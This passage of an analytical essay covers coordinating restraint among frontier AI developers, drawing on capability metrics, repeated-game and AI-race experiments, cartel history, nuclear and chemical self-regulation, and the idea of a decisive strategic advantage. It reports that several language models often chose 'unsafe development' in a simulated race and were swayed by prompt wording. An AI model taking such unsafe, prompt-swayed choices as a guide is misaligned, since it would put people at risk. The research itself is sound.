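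Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research"), gives some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149.

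Kaplan also argued that developers could alter the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Similarly, when American regulators fixed air fares, the airlines competed on meals and frequent flights instead.

OpenAI's own record supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov thought it far from certain that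 this holds for frontier developers, but if it does, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 20% more tokens. If the model with fewer tokens scores 0.80, the one with more scores 0.67, which is below Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the scores fall but not the scores themselves.

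That may be enough to detect a sprint. A rival needs to know whether a developer has sped up, and a sudden drop from that developer's earlier scores would be a warning even if nobody else's scores were comparable. But the scores would not reveal a sprint in reinforcement learning.

### Which instruments shorten the lag?

Perplexity can shorten the lag because a developer can measure it long before releasing a model. OpenAI's published record included a model it was still using only internally. But a company that publishes its own scores chooses when to publish them, and one that had secretly broken a limit would have a strong reason to wait.

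Computing power could give an even earlier warning, since a developer has to commit its chips before a large training run begins. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how a company allocates its computing power, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Deciding what to count is difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argued that a definition must work even when companies relabel their projects to escape it, and that it should include some harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up AI. Even a good definition would miss a sprint achieved by using the same chips more efficiently.

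In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This makes finished models a less reliable guide to what a rival can do, and strengthens the case for watching chips and training runs as well.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising of these instruments because they can check the others. They could monitor computing power and loss during training and tell rivals only whether the company is within its limits. This would reveal much less than sharing raw data, though antitrust law may still affect what rivals can share. To shorten the lag significantly, evaluators would need the right to report a breach within days, without waiting for the company to review a long report.

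## What happens when people or AI models play such games?

Quick reports from evaluators are useful only if developers would hold back when they expect their rivals to do the same. The theory of repeated games can't settle whether they would, because it allows both endless racing and lasting restraint. Experiments show what people do when both are possible. Experimenters can also change, one at a time, the payoffs, the number of players and the chance of meeting again, which nobody can do with the AI industry.

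### Games with an uncertain end

A laboratory session lasts about an hour, so experimenters create a shadow of the future by ending the game at random. A three-in-four chance of another round, for example, gives a discount factor d of 0.75.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used this method with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played prisoner's dilemmas on computers. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, games had a fixed length, known in advance and equal to the average length of the random games. Matching the lengths ruled out the possibility that students cooperated more in the random games simply because those games were longer. Each student played a series of games, each with a different partner.

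The table shows how often they cooperated after three games' experience of each kind.

| Round | Three-in-four chance of another round | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

Students cooperated about 10% of the time in single-round games, so in the last of four rounds they behaved almost as if they had no history together. The gap in the first round is more informative, because students who knew when the game would end already cooperated less, even though both groups expected to play four rounds on average.

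Dal Bó also tested the threshold for restraint, (T − R)/(T − P). T was always 100 and S was always 10, but one group of students played with R at 65 and P at 35, which gives a threshold of 0.54, and another with R at 75 and P at 45, which gives 0.45. With d at 0.5, mutual cooperation could therefore be an equilibrium only for the second group. Both players cooperated in 19% of that group's rounds, compared with 3% of the first group's. Few of the students can have calculated a threshold, but their behaviour differed in the direction the theory predicts.

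People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. People cooperated 55% of the time with a fixed partner and 6% of the time when they got a new partner every round. Frontier developers are in a situation more like the fixed-partner one, which favours cooperation, because they face the same few rivals year after year.

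### Why the threshold isn't enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices, and looked mainly at the opening round of each game. By their seventh game, people cooperated in that round 49% of the time when d was high enough to make restraint an equilibrium and 14% of the time when it wasn't.

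One reason is that the threshold leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating with someone who defects. S doesn't matter to a player who is sure of the partner, but few players are. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. Grim trigger is then the better choice if

$$d \ge \frac{T-R+P-S}{T-S}.$$

With the standard payoffs, this stricter threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.5. When d is between these thresholds, restraint is an equilibrium, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate about as rarely as in a single-round game. Above the stricter threshold, people cooperated in the first round of their seventh game 56% of the time.

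Even then, the results varied widely. Two of the experiments set d at 0.875, above the stricter threshold for each. With payoffs rescaled so that R is 3 and P is 1, one had T at about 3.7 and S at about 0.3, and 86% of people opened with cooperation. The other had T at 4 and S at −6, and only about a third did. The temptation to cheat was nearly the same in both, so cooperation was probably lower in the second because being the only one to cooperate led to a much heavier loss.

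An AI developer may race if stopping alone would mean losing its customers, investors and best researchers, even when the future is valuable enough, in theory, to sustain restraint. Protecting companies from such losses should therefore help sustain restraint more than the simple threshold suggests.

People also needed practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how much cooperation would increase if the chance of another round rose from 10.5% to 89.5%.

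| Experience | Opening cooperation, 10.5% chance of another round | Opening cooperation, 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 81% |

In their first game, people cooperated almost as often when the game was likely to be short as when it was likely to be long. They learned to treat the two differently by playing whole games with a series of partners. People were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. This is a problem for the claim about AI developers, who are still in their first game and can't start again with new rivals if it goes badly. Their executives do have long experience of dealing with competitors, which may partly make up for this.

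The experiments are more encouraging about retaliation, because most people who cooperated did so conditionally, as the theory requires. Three strategies accounted for most of what people did: defecting in every round, grim trigger and tit for tat. Hardly anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, which can do well in computer simulations.

### From two sellers to four

Experiments on the number of players usually involve markets. In the most common design, called a Cournot market, each participant acts as a firm and chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises. Firms can keep the price up by limiting output, but each gains by selling a little more while the others hold back.

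Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. The firms earn the most together by producing 50 units in total, which gives two firms 1,250 each or four firms 625 each. If each firm instead maximizes its own profit in a single round, two firms earn 1,111 each and four earn 400 each. Grim trigger can sustain the lower output if d is at least 0.53 with two firms and 0.61 with four. On this calculation, four patient firms should be able to sustain it nearly as well as two.

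In market experiments, players cooperate less as the number of firms grows. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran markets with two, three, four and five firms. Pairs cooperated to some extent by holding back output. Groups of three produced about as much as the single-round equilibrium predicts, and groups of four or five produced at least that much and never held back together. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier studies with two new experiments and also found that cooperation declined from two firms to three and again from three to four.

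Larger groups failed to sustain cooperation even when they had more time. In markets that Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to restrict output, but no group of four settled into doing so.

Uncertainty about what the others will do is a plausible reason that larger groups cooperate less. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of cooperating, a firm with one rival can be 80% confident that nobody will cheat, but a firm with three rivals can be only 51% confident. Martinez Martinez and Normann tested this by designing games in which adding players didn't make cooperation harder to sustain as an equilibrium. They attributed the remaining effect of group size to the greater risk of cooperating.

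These results are fairly encouraging about tacit coordination if Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that matter, but discouraging if there are four or more. The comparison isn't exact, because a firm in these markets gains only a higher price by holding back, whereas an AI developer may also avoid a disaster.

Communication helps players cooperate. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared markets in which firms set prices with and without a chance to communicate. Communication raised profits whatever the number of firms, and it helped medium-sized groups most. Pairs had less to gain because they can often cooperate without talking. A group of four or five developers may therefore depend on communication much more than a pair does, though the law may not allow it.

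### An AI race in the laboratory

None of these games has a finish line. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), whose payoffs appeared earlier among the models of AI races. In their study, 340 people recruited online completed the experiment in pairs, each person acting as a company in a technological race.

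In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and if they tied, each won 50.

Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If the players chose differently, the unsafe one got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. In the usual notation, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. A single round is a deadlock because P is higher than R.

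The only reason to choose safe development was the risk of a setback, which could make the winner lose everything. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group). A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Losers kept what they had earned.

The table compares the average value of an entire race to each player with what people did after the first round.

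| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

At the lowest risk, the whole race is still a deadlock, so we would expect frequent unsafe play. At the higher risks, both players would do far better if both were safe, but they still chose unsafe development more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% risk than at 60%, but they weren't. People's willingness to gamble, measured in an earlier task, also didn't predict their choices in the race.

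This is partly because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and faces a risk of only 10%. That player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. A rule against constant recklessness would not remove the temptation to make one unsafe choice.

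People seemed to respond to each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. For someone otherwise evenly split, that is a rise from 50% to about 70%. Some of this difference may arise because players who lean towards unsafe development provoke unsafe replies and so see more of them. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance.

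The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but the result is clear only after rounds in which both had been safe, and only if the analysis also includes each player's opening choice. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. Both findings came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han did after their original predictions failed. The experiment gives only modest support to the plausible idea that those who are behind take more risks.

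### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han were part of a larger team that had seven language models play the race, each against copies of itself (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). The table gives the share of unsafe choices for the five models with results at each level of risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
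|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models were more cautious than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33% of the time, compared with 56% for people. Opus was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. This is the most profitable strategy for two players who always act alike. Opus was likely to act like its opponent, which was a copy of itself, but a company can't count on its rivals to act as it does.

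GPT-5.4-nano's average in the table is the closest to the human one, but it reacted much less to its opponent than people did. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The opponent's last choice carried 48% of the weight in the prediction for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Retaliation can't deter a player that barely reacts to its rival.

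People also varied far more than any of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people. Almost every race by the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both of which began with a safe choice by each side.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model showed the steady decline in restraint seen in the market experiments. But these results aren't good evidence against such a decline, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each model played only ten races for each combination of group size and risk. Pham and colleagues warn against treating the differences as an effect of group size.

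It is also uncertain how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of another model, the small and fairly old Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time. More capable models might do much better.

The instructions also had a large effect. Describing a company's executive as a keen risk-taker rather than very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results therefore can't replace evidence about real executives. They would matter more directly if companies let AI models advise them on when to race, and the wording of the request might then determine the advice.

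### Role-play, small stakes and students

Role-play comes closer to real decisions because players can negotiate, keep secrets and misjudge one another. In Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies while AI advances over several simulated years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games. They reported that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, which were hard to keep robust.

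This is weaker evidence than the experiments. The people running a game help decide what happens when a team takes a risk, so a disaster after a race may reflect their beliefs about AI. No comparison group played the same scenario without rivals, and no money depended on the outcome.

The experiments paid their participants only small amounts. The students in Dal Bó's experiment earned an average of $18.94, and the 100-point prize in the AI race was worth £2. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or more tempted to win. Experiments with such small payments can probably show that a change in the rules affects behaviour, but probably can't predict how often a company with billions of dollars at risk would hold back.

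Executives may not play as students do. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a study by Waichman and colleagues that included managers. When participants couldn't communicate, pairs held back output more often than groups of three, but among the managers the difference wasn't statistically significant. Managers may be less sensitive to the number of rivals, or the study may have included too few managers to tell.

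Unlike the individual players in these experiments, a company also has a board, staff and investors who may disagree, which could slow a rash decision or make a promise harder to keep. It can study its rivals for months between choices. But after every round, most players saw exactly what their opponents had done, while a developer may wait months to discover that a rival has sped up. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette in which cooperation fell as the signals about other players became noisier.

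*Tacit Collusion*, a review of market experiments, found little sign that journals had distorted the record by publishing only successful results, but it cautioned that laboratory markets are only analogous to real ones. Laboratory games are least like real AI development in the danger involved. In the AI race experiment, a setback cost the winner a few pounds and did the loser no harm, so no player had to weigh the chance of winning against the risk of a disaster that would affect everyone.

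## Have other small industries restrained themselves?

Companies in other industries have faced similar choices, with large sums of money and sometimes many lives at stake. They have restrained themselves in two ways. In a price cartel, companies limit output or fix prices so that all of them earn more. In a safety programme, they spend money on precautions that competition alone wouldn't make them take. Pacing resembles a cartel in that developers would sell less than they could, and any of them could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. But its main benefit would be avoiding a disaster, which wouldn't appear in any company's profits.

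### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) brings together nine large samples of cartels and the detailed histories of nineteen industries. The table gives some of the paper's averages.

| Cartels | Average duration |
|---|---|
| International cartels of 1920–1939 that ended before the Second World War | 3.7 years |
| International cartels prosecuted in the 1990s | About 5 years |
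| Cartels prosecuted in the United States, 1950–1969 | 7.5 years |
| Japanese export cartels with government support | 10 years |
| Nineteen industries studied in detail | 14 years (median 6) |

Durations vary widely around these averages. In the large samples, about half of the cartels lasted less than five years, but between 12% and 37% lasted more than ten. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990, because one major producer refused to cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

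None of these samples is random, and nobody knows how long undiscovered cartels last. Prosecutors chose many of the cases, and historians tend to pick cartels with long or eventful lives, which probably explains the high average for the nineteen industries.

Even so, a rough comparison with pacing is possible. In Gan's scenario, a common rule on research would have to hold for 69 months. Roughly half of cartels collapse sooner than that, even though they raise their members' profits. A failed cartel can also start again, as sugar producers did six times between 1931 and 1978. A lapse in pacing might be harder to repair, because developers can't unlearn what they discover while racing.

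### What ends them

Levenstein and Suslow found that the most frequent causes of cartel failure were new competitors and disputes over the terms of the agreement. Secret cheating, which Stigler expected to destroy cartels, was a less frequent cause. Members have to divide up the market, and do so again when costs or demand change. Some price wars in bromine and tea were fights over the terms of the agreement rather than punishments for cheating.

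Cartel members can get better at bargaining with each other. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a working cartel in 1894, and their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. But the threat from new competitors tends to grow, because high prices attract outsiders, who have more time to enter the longer a cartel lasts.

AI developers would have to renegotiate more often than brewers, since a limit that made sense for one generation of models might be useless for the next. Rapid growth also makes cooperation harder. In a sample of 151 British industries that Levenstein and Suslow discuss, George Symeonidis found collusion most often in markets growing moderately. Very fast growth makes the future more valuable, but it also adds uncertainty and attracts new competitors.

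Group size had a less consistent effect on cartels than on cooperation in the laboratory. Among American cartels that Richard Posner studied, 52% of those with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the larger ones, but other studies found that cartels lasted longer in concentrated industries. Two or three firms may be able to coordinate without an explicit agreement, which would leave no cartel to study. In the international cartels of the 1990s with more than about half a dozen members, a trade association or a government played a key part in running the agreement.

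Enforcement also shortens cartels' lives. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that international cartels became significantly more likely to break up after 1995, when competition authorities began to pursue them harder.

The theory of repeated games predicts that patience sustains cooperation, and the same study offers a test of this. Market interest rates made little difference to how long cartels lasted, but cartels with financially weak members were more likely to break up. As Levenstein and Suslow noted in a later paper, a firm in financial trouble may care less about future profits. If this applies to AI, the developer most likely to abandon a pause may be the one running out of money, whatever its executives believe about the danger.

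### How the survivors kept order

Members of successful cartels put more effort into monitoring one another than into punishment. Some cartels sold everything through a joint agency, so members could not offer secret discounts. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a single facility that carried out every developer's largest training runs.

European cartonboard makers sent figures on their orders, production and sales to a third party, the Swiss company Fides, which sent back only the combined totals. Embedded evaluators could combine developers' figures on computing power in the same way.

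In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to compensate a member that had sold less, by buying citric acid from it. Senior executives set the broad terms, and their subordinates exchanged sales figures every month. The compensation resembles the penance that Farrell and Maskin analysed, because the offender pays and nobody has to start a price war. A developer that exceeded a limit on computing power could similarly give up part of its next allowance.

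Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels with a compensation scheme of this kind were significantly less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Cartels may retaliate because they are already in trouble, so the finding doesn't prove that retaliation causes breakups. But it gives little support to the idea that developers could sustain cooperation by repeatedly punishing one another.

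The benefits of monitoring are hard to measure for a similar reason, since cartels whose members distrust each other may be the most likely to use it. Zhou studied 135 cartels discovered by the European Commission and found no significant link between how long a cartel lasted and its use of information exchange and payments between members. After correcting for how cartels come to choose these methods, Zhou found results consistent with the methods making cartels last longer.

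Monitoring also has to keep up with evasion. American sugar refiners met every week, partly because members kept finding ways to cheat that their agreement hadn't covered. Kaplan warned that AI developers could find similar ways around a cap on perplexity.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, suffered the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Companies that owned other nuclear plants feared that the public and the government would blame the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

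Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* gives the fullest account of what followed. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, it describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the change after it. The operators were tied together financially as well as by reputation. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents, had in effect made them one another's insurers.

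INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes inspections about every two years, in which a team of 15 to 20 people evaluated each plant against standards that INPO and the industry had written together. The team, which included staff from other operators, watched the plant's crew respond to problems in a simulator. It then rated the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and told the chief executive the result in private. Later inspectors checked whether the plant had fixed its faults. INPO now also follows data from every plant between visits, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026.

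The inspections put pressure on the people who controlled the budgets. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that chief executives had to attend a meeting about the evaluations. The chairman of one large power company told the publication that he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear units but knew less about its coal plants.

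If a plant still didn't improve, INPO could take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never suspended a member. It had little need to, because a suspended operator would have struggled to get insurance, and the industry's collective insurer could read the inspection reports.

INPO could also turn to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

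In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' accident rates and total radiation doses had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

These are INPO's figures, and because every operator joined, there are no non-members to compare them with. Inspection also missed some problems. In 2002, serious deterioration of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio exposed a weak safety culture there. The regulator's role is disputed too. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight accused the NRC of favouring the industry and leaving some high-priority safety issues open for almost twenty years. If that was right, INPO deserves more of the credit for the improvement, but the regulator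 backing it was weaker than admirers of the system suppose.

Much of this safety work also paid for itself. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO's Jeff Place put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Operators that followed INPO's advice generated more electricity, whereas an AI developer that paces itself has to accept slower progress. INPO is therefore better evidence that rivals can enforce precautions than that they can agree to slow down.

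### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company couldn't rescue its reputation alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

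The programme had six codes covering more than a hundred management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to work continually to reduce waste, but it could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it hadn't expelled any for failing to meet the codes, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

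King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its emissions and that estimate, so a small dye works and a large fertiliser plant could be compared fairly.

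Large, well-known companies were more likely to be members, as Olson's theory would predict, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But so were companies that polluted more than their size and products would explain. They may have joined because membership made them look like everyone else.

Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a stricter test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped its members improve.

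The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly from the start, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The data cover only emissions, so the study couldn't detect any accidents the programme may have prevented.

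The association later tightened the rules. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme, with outside verification.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The table compares the two programmes with the position of AI developers at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers |
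|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blame | Strong, with shared accident costs | Strong | Likely, but rivals may gain customers |
| Inspection | By INPO and other operators | By each company of itself | By outsiders at Anthropic; others have pledged to use them |
| Penalty | Loss of membership and probably insurance | Expulsion, never used | Nothing comparable to losing insurance |
| Outside authority | A regulator able to close a plant | Regulators, but with no role in the programme | Government checks focused on release |
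| Barriers to entry | Very high | Low enough for many non-members | High at the frontier, lower just behind it |

Companies in both older industries expected to share the blame for an accident at any one of them. That helps explain why both programmes began, but not why only one seems to have worked. Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public or government distrusted or thought unsafe. But King and Lenox pointed out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing how the public sees them, without changing what they do. AI developers that feared only bad publicity might likewise settle for a code that reassures the public.

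AI companies also share blame less fully. After a modest accident at one company, some customers would probably move to a competitor that looked safer. Competitors would therefore have less incentive to help prevent modest accidents than to help prevent catastrophes, from which no company would gain.

Of these conditions, AI developers have made the most visible start on inspection, but INPO's version would be hard to copy. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reported that INPO had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, compared with the six METR evaluators at Anthropic. A nuclear engineer can inspect another company's plant without learning much that would help a competitor, whereas an OpenAI researcher would learn a great deal from inspecting Anthropic's training runs. AI developers therefore have to rely on independent evaluators who may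 know less about how such systems work.

King later described three features of effective programmes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. They use pressure from government or campaigners to discipline members. They judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and they give members a forum for making new rules. The need for a forum fits the history of cartels, many of which failed because their members couldn't agree on how to adapt.

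AI lacks a link between inspection and enforcement. An evaluator who finds that a developer has broken a limit can publish the finding, but INPO could give its findings to a regulator with the power to shut down the plant. A government check before release would give AI evaluators some of that power, but it would come too late to stop a secret training run, which might already have given the developer a lead.

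Relying on self-regulation once it succeeds is risky. Camacho reported that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, had cited the nuclear industry's strong safety culture in defending plans to reduce government inspections. If fear of the regulator helped create that culture, fewer inspections could weaken it.

Nuclear power differs from AI most in what companies can win. For most of INPO's early history, American power companies sold electricity in separate regional markets under government regulation. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs lost revenue, but it didn't lose customers to another nuclear operator, and there was no reward for being first. In prisoner's dilemma terms, T was barely higher than R. In Gan's scenario, by contrast, a developer is reluctant to delay mostly because it is competing to lead the market.

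Such a system can survive competition. INPO reported that operators kept sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors. But by then they had been cooperating for years, and they still weren't racing to invent anything.

The nuclear startups of 2026 are more like AI developers, since they are competing to bring new designs to market. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One more hoped to join, and three called membership of some kind possible. Place told Gallier that the newcomers wanted to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO was drafting confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to them. Insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, so they may eventually push these companies to cooperate. AI developers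 don't face this pressure, because they don't need an insurer's approval to begin a training run.

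## Does the chance of a decisive lead remove the future that restraint depends on?

American nuclear operators could expect to run reactors alongside one another for decades, but AI developers may not be rivals for that long. If one of them builds a system so capable that nobody can catch up, the rivalry ends, and so does the threat of retaliation that made restraint worthwhile.

The usual form of this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether anyone gets one depends on how far ahead the leader is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes a few weeks, a lead of a few months could be decisive, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

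The main reason to expect a fast transition is that AI may speed up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to improve itself might soon far surpass human ability. The developer with the best model would then also have the best tool for AI research, and might increase its lead over everyone else.

On this view, the chance of a decisive lead makes one round worth more than all the others combined, and whoever loses that round can't punish the winner. A developer that expects such a round should race when it comes, and perhaps long before.

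### Working backwards from the last round

If two selfish developers both know that the third generation of models from now will give whoever builds it first a decisive lead, they will race in that generation, and therefore in the two before it. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It also explains why the two would race throughout a game of exactly 200 rounds.

A little doubt about whether the rival is committed to restraint can delay this unravelling, but it helps least in the last few rounds, which matter most here.

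The unravelling also depends on the last round being a prisoner's dilemma. If fear of a catastrophe turns that round into a stag hunt, both developers can hold back without any threat of punishment. They can also make restraint in the last round depend on restraint in earlier rounds, so a developer that cheats early still has something to lose.

### An end that nobody can date

Nobody knows which generation of models, if any, will bring a decisive lead. Let h be the chance that the game stops after any given round (a different quantity from the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model). With d now measuring only impatience, a developer's effective discount factor is d(1 − h), and grim trigger sustains restraint if

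$$d(1-h) \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With d at 0.95 and h at 0.5, the left side is 0.475, just below the threshold of 0.5 for the standard payoffs, so a developer does slightly better by racing. Restraint is sustainable if h is at most about 0.47, which means the developers must expect a little over two rounds on average. Under the stricter threshold of 0.6, which fits laboratory behaviour better, the limit is 0.37.

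Uncertainty about the end therefore protects restraint well as long as the end is unlikely to come soon. But the chance of a decisive lead, h, probably isn't the same in every generation. Suppose both developers expect h to be 5% for the next four generations and 60% from the fifth onwards. Restraint can't hold from the fifth generation on. If both expect to race from that point regardless of what happened before, neither has a reason to hold back in the fourth generation, and the same reasoning rules out restraint in each earlier one, just as it would with a known last round. Restraint can therefore fail even if the developers don't know when the game will end, as long as they know when the end will become too likely.

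### Adding the prize

So far the end of the game has paid nobody anything. Let W be the value of winning a decisive lead, and q the amount by which racing against a restrained rival raises a developer's chance of winning it. The temptation payoff becomes T + qW, and restraint requires

$$d(1-h) \ge \frac{T+qW-R}{T+qW-P}.$$

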